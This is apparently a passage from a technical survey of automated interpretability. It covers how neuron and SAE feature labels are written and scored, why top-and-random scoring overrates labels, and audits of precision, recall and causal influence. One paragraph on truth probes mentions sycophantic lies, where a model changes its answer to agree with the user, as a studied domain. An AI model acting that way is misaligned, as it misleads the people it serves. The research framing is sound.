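Global directions are not just noise, even though the 1.9% in the last row is close to the 1.7% in the first. With 768 neurons and 915 tokens, there are about 700,000 pairs. By chance, we would expect only 0.05 pairs to pass in all four corpora, but more than 13,000 (1.9%) do.

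That baseline is rather easy to beat, though, because it assumes no trends in any corpus. If every corpus had its own trends, unrelated to those in the others, multiplying the four single-corpus rates would give 0.5%, still well below 1.9%. Common tokens might also raise the figure by passing more often in every corpus because their counts are less noisy. The directions of the trends are a better test, since noise wouldn't make them agree. If the directions were unrelated, a pair that passes in all four corpora would rise in all four or fall in all four only one time in eight. About 0.8% of all pairs rose in every corpus and another 0.8% fell in every corpus, together more than three quarters of the 1.9%.

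So BERT has some global directions, but a trend in one corpus is a poor guide to the others. About 27% of pairs pass in a typical corpus, and only 1.9% pass in all four. The test may miss some weak global trends, because a single fifth out of order is enough to fail a pair. It also covers only the 768 individual entries of the vector, and a global direction could be a combination of several entries. The 1.9% is therefore not an estimate of how much of BERT's knowledge is global.

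The double quotation mark passed in all four corpora for 125 neurons, the most of any token. Most of the other top tokens were function words, such as "can" (120 neurons) and "that" (91), though "god" also passed for 76. Someone who reads ten sentences about songs is unlikely to choose "uses the word *can* more often" as the label.

Even a more interesting global concept could be hard to find in a list of top examples. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine a corpus in which each sentence expresses exactly one concept, and a direction that combines ten global concepts. The top ten sentences might then include one for each concept and appear to have no pattern.

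Later studies of truth in language models have found a similar mixture of general and narrow directions. They use *probes*, linear classifiers trained on a model's activations to separate true statements from false ones. A probe's weights form a direction. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained one probe per task and found that most pairs of probes pointed in quite different directions, and that a probe worked on another task only when it was aligned with that task's probe. These directions look like a collection of dataset-level concepts.

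Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that a general direction can exist despite such failures, since a probe trained on one kind of statement may not find it. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on facts, logic, fiction, ethics or definitions worked on one another's statements but did little better than chance on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all of these, including the sycophantic lies, worked on each of them, so a general direction did exist. After removing the general directions from the activations, Ying and colleagues could still find others that worked in one domain and did little better than guessing in the rest, so the same model can have both general and domain-specific directions.

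The layer also matters. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements and tested them on negated versions. In layers 4 to 10, the probes scored almost all the true negated statements as false and the false ones as true. In the middle layers, this problem disappeared. Someone who tested only affirmative sentences could have labelled the early-layer direction "truth" because its accuracy on them was near-perfect.

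These probes started from statements that researchers had already marked as true or false, so they don't show how often a label from top examples describes a global concept. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) comes closer to showing this. It used a single corpus, CURE, to label SAE features for models used in medical search. The labels partly predicted the features' activations on five other corpora, so at least some of the meanings were not specific to CURE.

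### A unit with three roles

Local coherence can produce a pattern that has little to do with the unit. But a unit can also have several real roles, with each corpus showing one of them. Suppose a unit activates at 3 on questions about songs, 2 on sentences that open with a date, 1.5 on sentences about somebody handing over an object, and 0 on everything else. The three roles match the apparent meanings of neuron 221, but the numbers and the corpora below are invented.

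| Corpus | Song questions | Date openings | Handed objects | Top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 200 | 10 | 5 | 10 song questions |
| Encyclopedia | 0 | 500 | 20 | 10 date openings |
| Novels | 0 | 2 | 2,000 | 2 date openings, 8 handed objects |
| All three pooled | 200 | 512 | 2,025 | 10 song questions |

The first three searches lead to three different labels. Each is correct but incomplete, and someone who saw all three could work out that the unit has three roles. The pooled search covers more text than any of the others but reveals less about the unit. Handed objects are ten times as common as song questions in the pooled corpus, but every song question ranks above every handed object. A pooled list would need more than 200 sentences to include a date opening, and more than 712 to include a handed object.

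Pooling would thus produce a stable label, since adding more novels or encyclopedia articles would not change the top ten. A researcher could easily take this stability as a sign that the label is complete. In the BERT data, the 62% of cases without overlap are those where pooling two corpora would hide one of them this way. Pooling would also hide a role only if the two lists had different patterns.

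Some units in real models have several roles. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A search for its top examples in a Korean newspaper archive would show only the Korean text.

Bricken and colleagues also show with a calculation why training can favour such a neuron. Suppose there are four equally common contexts, each followed by its own token, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only in the first context, the model predicts correctly there and guesses among three tokens elsewhere, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it fires in the first two contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The neuron with two roles gives better predictions, even if the two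 contexts have nothing in common.

### What a sample misses

In the toy case, every role appears somewhere in the pooled corpus. A real sample may lack a role altogether. Suppose a context occurs once per 100 million tokens on average, and somebody draws 10 million tokens at random. The sample should contain 0.1 occurrences on average, and the probability of at least one is

$$1-\left(1-10^{-8}\right)^{10^7}\approx 1-e^{-0.1}\approx 0.095$$

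or about 10%. One occurrence would hardly be enough for a label, either. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted a pattern only if at least three sentences shared it, and the chance of three or more occurrences in this sample is about 0.015%.

Many searches use less text than this. For Gemma 2 2B, Neuronpedia's search covered 36,864 prompts of 128 tokens each, according to *From Input to Output* (2026). *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), which compares labels across four corpora, used 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens from each corpus. The table gives the chance of finding the same rare context in samples of different sizes.

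| Sample | Tokens | At least one occurrence | At least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| One corpus in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* | 0.32 million | 0.3% | practically 0 |
| Neuronpedia's search for Gemma 2 2B | 4.7 million | 4.6% | 0.002% |
| The sample in the calculation | 10 million | 9.5% | 0.015% |
| Neuronpedia's search for the refusal feature | 122 million | 70% | 12% |
| A much larger search | 1 billion | over 99.9% | 99.7% |

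These figures hold only if occurrences are scattered independently. In practice, a rare subject tends to come up many times in one document and then rarely elsewhere, so a random selection of documents is more likely to miss it than the table shows. The calculation also treats the context as equally rare everywhere. A context that occurs once per 100 million tokens of web text may be common in a hospital's records, where a model might be in use.

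Some units rarely fire even in their main role. In the larger Gemma 2 9B SAE that Paulo and colleagues studied, 30% of features fired no more than 200 times in 10 million tokens. If 1% of such a feature's activations came from a secondary role, the sample would contain at most two examples of that role.

Small samples can also miss the text that activates a unit most strongly. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, searched 10 million tokens for text whose activations matched given activations from Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba. The best match reached an average cosine similarity of about 0.60 (1 is a perfect match), and each doubling of the corpus added about 0.025. A model they trained to write matching text reached 0.80 on its first attempt. If the gain per doubling stayed the same,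 a search would need a corpus of some 2.5 billion tokens to do as well. They also generated eight texts for each of 512 SAE features. For 31% of the features, at least one of these texts produced a higher activation than anything in the corpus.

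## How are labels written and scored automatically?

A small group of people could read the lists of top sentences for BERT, but GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 307,200 feed-forward neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label all of them and to test each label, which produced a score for it. Most later work on automatic labelling adapts their method, including their choices of which texts to search and which to use for scoring.

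### Explain, simulate, score

The method has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads a neuron's top examples, with the activation next to each token, and writes a short label.
2. GPT-4 reads the label and some other texts, without the real activations, and predicts the activation at each token. The model in this role is the *scorer*.
3. A program computes the correlation between the real and predicted activations.

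If $a_i$ is the real activation at token *i*, $s_i$ is the predicted one, and a bar marks an average, the *simulation score* is

$$\rho=\frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(s_i-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2\ \sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}}$$

Perfect predictions score 1 and useless ones score about 0. Multiplying every prediction by the same positive number doesn't change the score, so the scorer has to predict where the neuron fires and how strongly relative to other places, but doesn't need to match the absolute values.

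Accounts of the search for top examples differ. In *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) report that the search covered 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from GPT-2's training data, and that GPT-4 saw the top five. In *Automated Interpretability*, their notes for a university course, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) give the figures as 50,000 excerpts and the top 20. Lee and colleagues worked with OpenAI's released code, so their figures are probably more reliable. By those figures, the search covered 3.8 million tokens, somewhat fewer than Neuronpedia's search for Gemma 2 2B.

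More than 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, got a label that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI said most of these neurons were not very interesting and the vast majority of labels scored poorly. Atkinson and Feucht give a mean score of 0.147 for layer 10, and scores were lower in later layers. Lee and colleagues relabelled random neurons from every layer using GPT-4 and the original instructions, scored the labels with a version of GPT-3.5, and got a mean of 0.12.

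A low score can mean that the label is bad or that no short label would fit the neuron. GPT-4's labels had some room for improvement, since people wrote better ones. Scores also rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its label based on how the neuron responded to them.

Bills and colleagues also tried changing the unit to fit the label. They started from a random direction in layer 10, had GPT-4 label it and predict its activations, and adjusted the direction's weights to raise the correlation with those predictions. Then they wrote a new label and repeated these steps. The resulting directions had a mean score of 0.718, higher than the scores of about 98.5% of the neurons. Because this procedure maximises the score, a high score is weaker evidence here that the model uses the direction.

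### Putting the predictions back into the model

A correlation gives no information about whether the activations matter to the model's output. Bills and colleagues had a second score for this, the *ablation score*. They ran GPT-2 XL on a text, replaced the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones, and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. They then did the same with the neuron's average activation in place of the predictions. Atkinson and Feucht write the score as

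$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{AvgJSD}\big(m(x,\,n=s(x))\,\|\,m(x)\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{AvgJSD}\big(m(x,\,n=\mu)\,\|\,m(x)\big)\big]}$$

Here $m(x)$ is the model's normal output on text *x*, $n=s(x)$ marks the run with predicted activations, and $n=\mu$ marks the run with the neuron's mean activation. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If the average JSD from the normal output is 0.02 with the predictions and 0.08 with the mean, the score is 1 − 0.02/0.08 = 0.75. A score of 0 means the predictions made from the label preserved the output no better than the mean did, and a negative score means they did worse.

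The ablation score is more sensitive than the correlation to the size of the predictions, since predictions with the right pattern but ten times too large would disrupt the model's output. It also takes a lot of compute. Bills and colleagues found that the correlation was a reasonable substitute and mostly used that.

### Why half of the scoring text is top examples

Scoring on random text can fail because many units fire so rarely that a small random sample may not activate them at all. The real activations are then all zero, and the correlation is undefined. Researchers may also want to know whether a label fits a polysemantic neuron's strongest activations, even if it doesn't fit the rest. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported *top-and-random* scores, computed on a mix of top examples and random text.

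A small invented example shows how the mixture affects the score. Suppose that a unit fires strongly on apologies and weakly on dates and times, and that its label is "apologies". The scorer predicts 1 for words of apology and 0 for everything else. Here is a top example:

| Token | We | are | sorry | for | the | delay | and | apologise | again | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
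| Prediction | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The mean activation is 1.4 and the mean prediction is 0.2. The sum in the numerator works out as 14 − 10 × 1.4 × 0.2 = 11.2. The two sums under the root are 100 − 10 × 1.4² = 80.4 and 2 − 10 × 0.2² = 1.6, so

$$\rho=\frac{11.2}{\sqrt{80.4\times 1.6}}\approx 0.99$$

And here is an excerpt of random text:

| Token | Sorry | , | the | shop | opens | on | 3 | May | at | noon |
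|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Prediction | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The unit fires on four tokens, and the label predicts only one of them. The same calculation gives

$$\rho=\frac{2-10\times 0.6\times 0.1}{\sqrt{(10-3.6)\times(1-0.1)}}=\frac{1.4}{2.4}\approx 0.58$$

Top-and-random scoring puts all 20 tokens together:

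$$\rho=\frac{16-20\times 1\times 0.15}{\sqrt{(110-20)\times(3-0.45)}}=\frac{13}{15.15}\approx 0.86$$

This would put the label among OpenAI's best thousand or so, although the label misses most of what the unit does in ordinary text. The dates have little effect on the correlation because it depends on squared values, and the two strong apologies contribute 100 of the 110 in the sum of squared activations. OpenAI gave a suitably narrow description of a score of 0.8, saying that the label accounts for most of the neuron's behaviour at its highest activations, according to GPT-4.

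Scores on real units fall in the same way. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) got much lower scores on random text alone than on the mixture, though SAE features still beat the alternatives, especially in early layers. The paper calls random text the true test of a label if the sample is large enough. With small samples, random-text scores probably underrate SAE features, which fire less often than the other units compared.

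Top-and-random scoring also overrates labels that are too broad. A label has high *recall* if it fits most of the texts that activate the unit, and high *precision* if the unit activates on most of the texts that fit the label. Top examples test recall. Testing precision requires texts that fit the label but don't activate the unit, and a few random excerpts are unlikely to include any. EleutherAI, an AI research group, gives the example of a scorer that predicts an activation on every "stop", whatever the context, and still gets a high correlation.

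Suppose that a unit fires on one text in 1,000 and that its label fits those texts plus an equal number of others. Over all text, the correlation between firing and fitting the label is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.001\times 0.998}{0.002\times 0.999}}\approx 0.71$$

compared with 1 for the correct label. Now take a sample of 25 top examples and 25 random texts. The chance that it contains even one of the extra texts is 1 − 0.999²⁵, or about 2.5%. In the other 97.5% of samples, the broad label gets exactly the same score as the correct one.

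### Cheaper scores for millions of features

SAEs made cost a serious problem, because a single SAE can have more than 100,000 features. Paulo and colleagues argue that it's enough for a label to tell apart texts that activate a feature and texts that don't, because an SAE feature is at zero nearly everywhere. They proposed four scores that use this idea:

- For *detection*, the scorer reads several excerpts and decides which of them activate the feature.
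- For *fuzzing*, the excerpts have some tokens marked, and the scorer decides in which excerpts the marks are on the tokens that activate the feature.
- For *surprisal*, a language model calculates how much more probable a text becomes when the label precedes it. A good label should help more with activating texts than with others.
- For *embedding*, a small model turns the label and the texts into vectors. The vectors of activating texts should be closer to the label's vector.

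Paulo and colleagues illustrate detection and fuzzing with a feature for American football positions, especially "tight end". In detection, the scorer judges whether a sentence about the Patriots' tight end activates the feature. In fuzzing, the scorer might see a sentence about coaches with the word "about" marked, which it should reject. A label that gives the right words but the wrong contexts can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score.

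For surprisal, with **x** as the text, *z* as the label and *z*₀ as a fixed dummy label, the benefit of the label is

$$I(\mathbf{x})=\log p(\mathbf{x}\mid z)-\log p(\mathbf{x}\mid z_0)$$

The score is the chance that a randomly chosen activating text has a higher *I* than a randomly chosen non-activating one. This is called the AUROC, and random guessing gives 0.5. The embedding score is also an AUROC, but it uses each text's closeness to the label instead of *I*.

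| Score | Estimated cost for 100,000 features | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | $3,600 | 0.60 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |
| Surprisal | no estimate | 0.34 |
| Embedding | about $50 | 0.32 |

The costs are for 100 excerpts per feature, with Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer for simulation, detection and fuzzing. The simulation cost is for predicting all the activations in a text at once, which requires access to probabilities that many commercial providers don't reveal. Predicting one token at a time would cost $18,700.

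The human ratings covered only 81 labels, so the approximate 95% intervals are wide, from 0.55 to 0.79 for fuzzing and from 0.44 to 0.72 for simulation. Because these intervals overlap, fuzzing may not be the best of the three leading scores. The evidence that it beats the two weakest scores is stronger.

Human ratings also may not be the right standard. The raters saw a label with a text and chose one of four options, ranging from "not related" to a label that describes the activation. Their ratings measure how well a label fits the text they saw, but give little evidence about whether other texts that fit the label would produce activations. Lee and colleagues had five of their own team rate labels from 1 to 5 with the neuron's activations on screen. They used neurons whose labels had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's data. GPT-4's new labels averaged 4.4, but labels written in the same way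 for neurons from this group had a mean simulation score of only 0.23. The weaker scorer may explain part of the discrepancy, but people can evidently find a label convincing even when it predicts activations badly.

Paulo and colleagues added a fifth score for labels that describe how a feature affects the model's output. They strengthen the feature while the model writes and measure whether the resulting text makes the label easier to predict. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test. For example, one feature in Gemma 2 9B makes the model write words connected with reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description.

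### Labelling in 2026

Recent work mostly uses some version of these methods. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which tests a language model designed to have few active neurons at a time, had GPT-4o mini label 100 random neurons using each neuron's top examples. GPT-4o mini then used only the label to sort 20 new examples per neuron, half of which activated the neuron. It sorted 86.6% correctly, compared with 60.5% for neurons from an ordinary model that predicts text equally well. The activating examples were sampled in proportion to activation, so a text with an activation of 8 was four times as likely to appear as one with an activation of 2. The result therefore still depends mainly on strong activations.

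Some recent work still scores labels by correlation. *NeuronScope* (2026) splits a polysemantic neuron's behaviour into several parts, describes each, and revises the descriptions after checking them against activations. It reports higher correlations than methods that write a label in a single step.

Neuronpedia still offers the 2023 method as *oai_token-act-pair*, with newer models writing the labels. Another of its methods, *np_max-act-logits*, is based on the one Anthropic used to label features in its maps of how features influence one another.

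When a unit has several labels, a score could help a user choose between them, but many labels on Neuronpedia don't have one. The page for one neuron in GPT-2 small, for example, shows a label written by a user and another by GPT-4 Turbo, both marked "No Scores".

### Can a score pick out the correct label?

To check a score, researchers need units whose correct labels they already know. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* used the output neurons of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL. Each neuron gives the probability that a particular token comes next, so its correct label is that token. The study took the neurons for the 500 most common tokens, set aside 5% of them for tuning, and paired the rest with both correct and incorrect labels. It then ranked the pairs by each of 17 measures, using 204,800 tokens of web text, to see how well each measure placed the correct pairs at the top.

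The study also altered correct labels. In one test, it marked random extra tokens as fitting the label until the label covered twice as much text. In another, it removed half of the text the label covered. A useful measure should give the altered label a lower score. The table shows how often this happened, with GPT-2 small first and GPT-2 XL second.

| Measure | Rank among 17, both models | Score fell when label was too broad | Score fell when label was too narrow |
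|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, all text | 1st | 100%, 100% | 97%, 99% |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 15th | 48%, 51% | 69%, 75% |
| Balanced accuracy | 4th | 10%, 9% | 98%, 100% |
| Recall | 6th | 0%, 0% | 98%, 100% |

Correlation is the best of the 17 measures on all the text, but among the worst on a sample of top and random examples. The study attributes correlation's failure on broad labels to the large share of top examples in that sample, which makes the measure behave more like recall.

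But this doesn't fully explain why top-and-random correlation ranks 15th. Recall ignores precision and still ranks 6th, because most of the incorrect labels in this test were unrelated tokens, not slightly broader versions of the correct one. Top-and-random correlation also used only 25 top and 25 random tokens, while the full correlation used 204,800, so some of the gap between them is probably noise. A correlation on 50 purely random tokens would be a useful comparison. It might do even worse, because many of these neurons would activate little or not at all on such a sample.

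The result for balanced accuracy matters for newer scores such as detection. Balanced accuracy is the average of the scorer's accuracy on active texts and its accuracy on silent ones, and detection measures this when it uses equal numbers of both. Suppose a scorer is right about 90% of each, for a detection score of 0.9, and the feature fires in one text out of 10,000. In 10,000 ordinary texts, the scorer would wrongly mark about 1,000 silent texts as active and would have a 90% chance of catching the active one. Only about one in 1,100 of the texts it marked as active would activate the feature. The label could still be very good for telling active texts from random ones, but nearly all the predictions that the feature fires would be wrong.

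Measuring correlation over a large body of text avoids this problem but can be expensive. The study could use all its text because a program can check whether a token is the right one, but a person or a language model has to judge whether each text fits a label such as "refusal or disclaimer". Cutting 204,800 tokens into excerpts of 32 tokens gives 6,400 excerpts, 64 times as many as in Paulo and colleagues' estimates. With that many excerpts, fuzzing 100,000 features would cost about $43,000, and simulation about $230,000.

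Output neurons are also unusually easy to label because each has a single correct answer, unlike polysemantic units, so the ranking may not fully apply to those units. Even if a measure identifies the best label for one body of text, that label may not hold on another. OpenAI warned in 2023 that even its high-scoring labels might do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because they only describe a correlation.

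### High scores for models that have learned nothing

A label can also be accurate without showing that the model has learned anything interesting. Heap and colleagues compared random Pythia models with trained ones, scoring labels by fuzzing and detection for 100 features per SAE, with Llama 3.1 70B as both explainer and scorer. They made the random models by replacing every weight, by replacing all weights except each token's starting vector, or by using Pythia's saved weights from before training. In all three cases, the scores were much closer to the trained model's than to the control's.

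Their examples show how features in a random model can get high scores. In a model from before training, one feature activated most strongly on the word "trainers", whether it meant tennis coaches, training devices or running shoes. A scorer given that word can predict the activations very well. The high score is correct, but the feature reflects the word's spelling more than any meaning represented in the model. Some labels didn't even identify the shared word. For example, a feature in another random model fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but the explainer described it as nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

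To measure the difference between such features and more abstract ones, Heap and colleagues looked at how a feature's activation is spread over tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of the total activation in the top examples that falls on token type *t*, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log p_t$$

A feature that fires only on "Stark" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight different words has an entropy of log 8. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models it was generally lower and didn't rise in this way.

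Entropy is informative about quality only together with the score, since the control had the highest entropy and its labels were useless. In the random models, features that fired on a wider variety of words tended to have worse labels, but the trained model also had some features that fired on many different words and still had accurate labels. An average score hides these features, so Heap and colleagues recommend routinely running the same labelling and scoring on a randomised copy of the model.

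## Do high-scoring labels hold on new text that fits them?

Top-and-random scoring seldom includes text that fits the label but doesn't activate the unit, so researchers have to write or search for such text. Huang, Geiger and colleagues did this in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) for neurons whose labels had scored well. On average, the neurons didn't activate on about a third of the text that their labels described.

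### Precision and recall

One can treat a label as a prediction that the unit fires on every text that fits the label and on no other text. For a given set of test texts, its precision and recall are

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{texts that fit the label and activate the unit}}{\text{texts that fit the label}},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\text{texts that fit the label and activate the unit}}{\text{texts that activate the unit}}$$

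A label needs both high precision and high recall. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* gives the example of a neuron that fires only on pets, meaning dogs and cats. The label "animals" has perfect recall, because everything that activates the neuron is an animal, but its precision is lower because the neuron doesn't fire on wolves. The label "dogs" has perfect precision but misses the cats. Only "pets" is perfect on both. Researchers often combine the two in the F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is high only if both are high.

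The names differ between papers because some authors treat the unit as a detector for the concept, and others treat the label as a prediction about the unit.

| Question | If the label is the prediction | If the unit is the detector |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the text that fits the label activates the unit? | Precision of the label | Sensitivity of the unit |
| How much of the text that activates the unit fits the label? | Recall of the label | Specificity of the unit |

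Templeton and colleagues use the names in the last column. Their "specificity" also differs from specificity in medical statistics, which is the share of negative cases that a test correctly identifies as negative. Almost any SAE feature would score high on the medical definition, because it is inactive on nearly all text.

Two papers can also use the same name for figures that aren't comparable. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) reports an average precision of 0.85 and recall of 0.64 for labels of features in Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta. These figures come from detection and fuzzing, in which a language model guesses which texts or marked words activate the feature. The inactive texts in these tests usually have little to do with the label, so the language model can reject them easily.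 A precision of 0.85 would be much more impressive if every test text fitted the label.

### An audit of 300 neurons

Huang and colleagues tested labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL as part of the work by Bills and colleagues. They randomly picked 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8. The simulation score is the correlation between a neuron's real activations and those predicted from its label.

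To measure precision, they asked GPT-3.5 to list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and to write a sentence around each one. They checked whether the neuron fired on the word or phrase. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for words and phrases that activated the neuron, and asked GPT-3.5 whether each one fitted the label. They checked by hand and found more than 95% of the sentences valid. Most of the mistakes involved labels about spelling, which a short program could check instead. They also removed sentences where the label was too vague for a clear answer.

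GPT-4's labels had an average precision of 0.64, recall of 0.50, and F1 of 0.56, compared with an F1 of 0.00 when Huang and colleagues paired labels with randomly chosen neurons. On average, half of the text that activated a neuron didn't fit its label.

The F1 scores had a correlation of −0.1 with the original simulation scores. With 300 neurons, the 95% interval runs from about −0.21 to 0.01, which includes zero. A label that scored 0.95 was therefore probably no safer to rely on than one that scored 0.8. Simulation scores may still be useful over a wider range, because the audit left out every neuron that scored below 0.8, and labels that scored 0.1 might well have done worse.

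Labels about the form of words, such as their spelling, had an average precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest. A rule about form is easier to state exactly than a rule about a subject.

The audit by Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing. The simulation score depends mainly on the strongest activations, so a label could score well by describing those and still have low recall because it misses the weak ones. A stricter threshold might have raised recall, but it would have lowered precision, because the neuron would have counted as firing on less of the text that fits the label.

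### What the errors look like

These examples come from labels in the audit:

| Label | Fits the label, but the neuron is silent | Doesn't fit, but the neuron fires |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | "Thursday" at the start of a sentence | A sentence about Philadelphia |
| Color-related words | "magenta" | A sentence about opening a bakery |
| Reflexive pronouns | "She prepared herself" | A sentence about a doorknob |
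| Technology, especially Linux and robots | "Ubuntu", a version of Linux | A sentence about a restraining order |

Some errors have an obvious pattern. One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on days only when they followed the word "on", and it also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" after "on". A better label would have mentioned the preposition. But if all the top examples are about days, an explainer can't see from them that the neuron also fires on "Facebook", and could easily treat the "on" as incidental.

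Another neuron had the label "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". Huang and colleagues wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in one adjective, such as "The pandemic had a negligible impact on the economy" and the same sentence with "drastic" instead. The neuron responded about as strongly to large changes as to small ones, so it seems to respond to descriptions of how big a change is, whether large or small. A hand check of 100 labels with recall errors found at least six that involved opposites. One neuron labelled for the word "below" fired on "above".

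In most cases that Huang and colleagues inspected, however, the extra text had no clear relation to the label but formed a coherent group of its own. We would expect this from polysemantic neurons whose other roles didn't appear among the top examples.

Some disagreements depend on how the label is read. One label in OpenAI's data is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". If this includes question marks, not firing on one is an error of precision. If it doesn't, firing on one is an error of recall. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related to", which can also be ambiguous. For example, "mentions of pizza and related food items" could cover mozzarella, lasagne or both. Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, might be better for explanations. That would make precision easier to measure, but a concept like "sarcasm"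 seems hard to express in such a language.

### How a half-wrong label can get a perfect score

Huang and colleagues calculate how easily OpenAI's score could miss a label that is too broad. Suppose that a neuron fires only on "2000", and that its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The score used ten texts per neuron, five with top activations and five chosen at random, so the error can only show up if one of the five random texts contains "2001". If *n*% of texts in the corpus do, the chance of this is

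$$1-\left(1-\frac{n}{100}\right)^5\approx \frac{5n}{100}$$

or about 5*n*%. For *n* = 0.1 the chance is 0.5%, so in 99.5% of cases the label could get a perfect score. A sample would need about 3,000 random texts for a 95% chance of including "2001" at least once. If one instead writes 20 test sentences by choosing between the two years at random, the chance of never testing "2001" is about one in a million.

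The score would still be high in the unlucky 0.5% of cases. Suppose each top example contains "2000" once, the neuron's activation is the same each time, and one random text contains "2001" once. The scorer then predicts six activations, five of which are real. With ten texts of 64 tokens each, the correlation is about √(5/6) ≈ 0.91, which is above the threshold of 0.8.

Calling this label half wrong assumes that the two years matter equally. If "2000" occurred nine times as often as "2001" in ordinary text, the neuron would fire on 90% of the occurrences that fit the label. Huang and colleagues' test sentences give common and rare cases the same weight, so their precision of 0.64 doesn't estimate how often a label would be right in ordinary text. It may still be the more useful figure for an auditor, because someone who watches a unit labelled "weapons" wants it to fire on weapons that are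 rarely mentioned too.

### Do the labelled neurons affect the model's answers?

A neuron could fire on exactly the text that fits its label and still have no influence on what the model does with that text. To test for influence, Huang and colleagues used *interchange interventions*, which copy an activation from one run of the model into another:

1. Run the model on a source text, such as "The year after 2000 is", and store the neuron's activation.
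2. Run the model on a base text, such as "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's activation with the stored one.
3. Check whether the model gives the answer that belongs to the source text. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001 instead of 2024.

With *s* as the source text, *b* as the base text, *z* as the stored activation and τ as the relevant part of the model's answer, the neuron passes if

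$$\tau\big(M_{a\leftarrow z}(b)\big)=\tau\big(M(s)\big)$$

for every pair of texts. This is a lot to ask of one neuron, so Huang and colleagues also changed many neurons together. They chose concepts such as numbers, verbs, locations and names of people, and two tasks for each, including unit conversion and naming a country's capital. GPT-2 XL could do all of these tasks without errors on the chosen inputs. They then changed a growing share of a layer's neurons across 256 pairs of texts, starting with those whose labels matched the concept and had the highest scores.

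On most tasks, choosing neurons by their labels worked about as well as choosing them at random. Labels about numbers did somewhat better than chance. Ranking neurons by how closely their activation followed the concept in the test texts worked far better than either method, and in the first layer the top 20% of neurons by this measure produced 80% of the effect. The relevant neurons therefore existed, but the labels were little help in finding them. No single neuron changed the model's answer on any task.

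The ranking by activation had an advantage, because Huang and colleagues calculated it from the same texts they used for the test. It's also a little unfair to expect a label that describes a neuron's input to identify the neurons behind a particular answer. A neuron that fires on place names might matter for spelling them and not for naming capitals. But someone who wanted to edit the model's knowledge of capitals might well start with neurons labelled "locations", and this experiment suggests they would do no better than picking neurons at random.

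SAE features have given more encouraging results under stronger interventions. Templeton and colleagues set their Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest normal activation, and Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. They had labelled the feature from texts that activate it, and the label matched the feature's effect in a conversation where it would normally be inactive. The test was much less strict than an interchange intervention, because the activation was far outside its normal range and the model only had to change the subject, not give a particular answer.

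### SAE features and the text they miss

Templeton and colleagues also had Claude 3 Opus rate how well the labels of a few features fitted about 1,000 activating texts each. The labels fitted almost all the texts with strong activations, so recall was high for the text that activates these features most. They said it was harder to measure how reliably a feature fires on text that fits its label.

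Two months later, Turner, Jermyn and Batson (2024) tried to measure this in *Measuring feature sensitivity using dataset filtering*, an update on Anthropic's research site, the Transformer Circuits Thread. They took three of the same features, labelled for brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions. A language model rated existing snippets of text for relevance to each label, on a scale up to 10, and people checked some of the ratings. Turner and colleagues then looked at the snippets rated 9 or 10.

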